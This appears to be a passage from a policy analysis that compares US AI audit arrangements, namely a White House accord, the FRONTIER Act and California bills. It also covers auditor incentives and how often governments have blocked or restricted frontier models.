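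The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. It has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pays for the work, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The auditor must be independent, but companies can interpret "independent" differently.

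The board committee is the most useful part of the design, because it lets auditors bypass the managers they criticise, as Transluce can at OpenAI. But the directors also have a duty to a company that is racing its competitors, and they can release a model despite an alarming report. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will have a large part in setting the standards for their own audits, as well as choosing the auditors.

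### The FRONTIER Act and the state bills

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would make audits compulsory for the largest developers. It would license private organisations to check whether a developer has adequately reduced its catastrophic risks, and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work proves unsound, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach. OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

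The bill's sponsors also accept part of the competition argument. Obernolte wants rules that keep the United States the global leader in AI and do not undermine American innovation. The bill would set national standards so that companies do not face different rules in different states, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have also taken up outside audits.

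The 2025 version of California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed giving AI developers a defence against some lawsuits if their models were certified by private organisations approved by the state's attorney general. The attorney general could withdraw approval from an organisation that lost its independence from the industry. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct.

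| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act bill | California SB 813, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, for the largest developers | No |
| Who approves auditors? | No outside body | The federal government | The state attorney general |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | Presumably the company, from those licensed | The company, from those approved |
| What follows a bad finding? | A board committee oversees repairs | The government can intervene if a catastrophe is imminent | The company gets no certificate and no legal defence |
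| Who supports it? | Trump and six companies | Members of both parties and Fathom; OpenAI supports compulsory audits | McNerney and Fathom |

Fathom itself wants the federal bill strengthened so that the government can make a company close a gap early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent. The sponsors' earlier draft required a developer to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Such an auditor would have about as much power as QinetiQ had over the Nimrod, and perhaps less, because the Nimrod team wanted QinetiQ's signature.

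Competition between auditors is a larger problem. Fathom expects it to improve their methods, and revocable licences are meant to stop it from rewarding leniency. But if an auditor approves an unsafe model that has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, there is only about a 5% chance that a disaster will expose the mistake within five years and lead to the auditor losing its licence. If the auditor refuses the model, it might lose the client at once. The risk of losing the licence outweighs the risk of losing the client only if the auditor has more than about 20 clients of equal value, and the bill's strictest rules would cover only a handful of developers.

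Revocation would work better if the government could discover poor audits without waiting for a disaster, for example through backchecks like those in Gujarat. A strengthened CAISI might do these checks. The sponsors' earlier draft would have put CAISI in charge of licensing auditors, giving it a legal duty that an official could not cancel informally.

Congress has only until 3 January 2027 to pass the FRONTIER Act. Otherwise the bill will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

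### Refusals so far

By December 2026 the American government had blocked two models for two or three weeks and delayed a third. Politicians and their advisers made those decisions, apparently with little influence from the government's own testers. AISI has no power to block a model. The European AI Office has sent requests for information, but there are no reports that it has restricted or recalled a model.

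The European office has had its powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether it is lenient. If a properly strict reviewer would restrict one model in 20, it would still have about a 60% chance of restricting none of the first ten it examined. It would have to examine 59 models before the chance of having restricted none fell below 5%. Few companies make frontier models, so examining that many could take years.

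Counting restrictions would also be an incomplete measure of a reviewer's effect. A developer worried about the AI Office may add safeguards, delay a model's release in Europe or not release it there at all. Added safeguards would be a success for the reviewer, but a delayed or withheld release could either protect Europeans or deprive them of a useful product.
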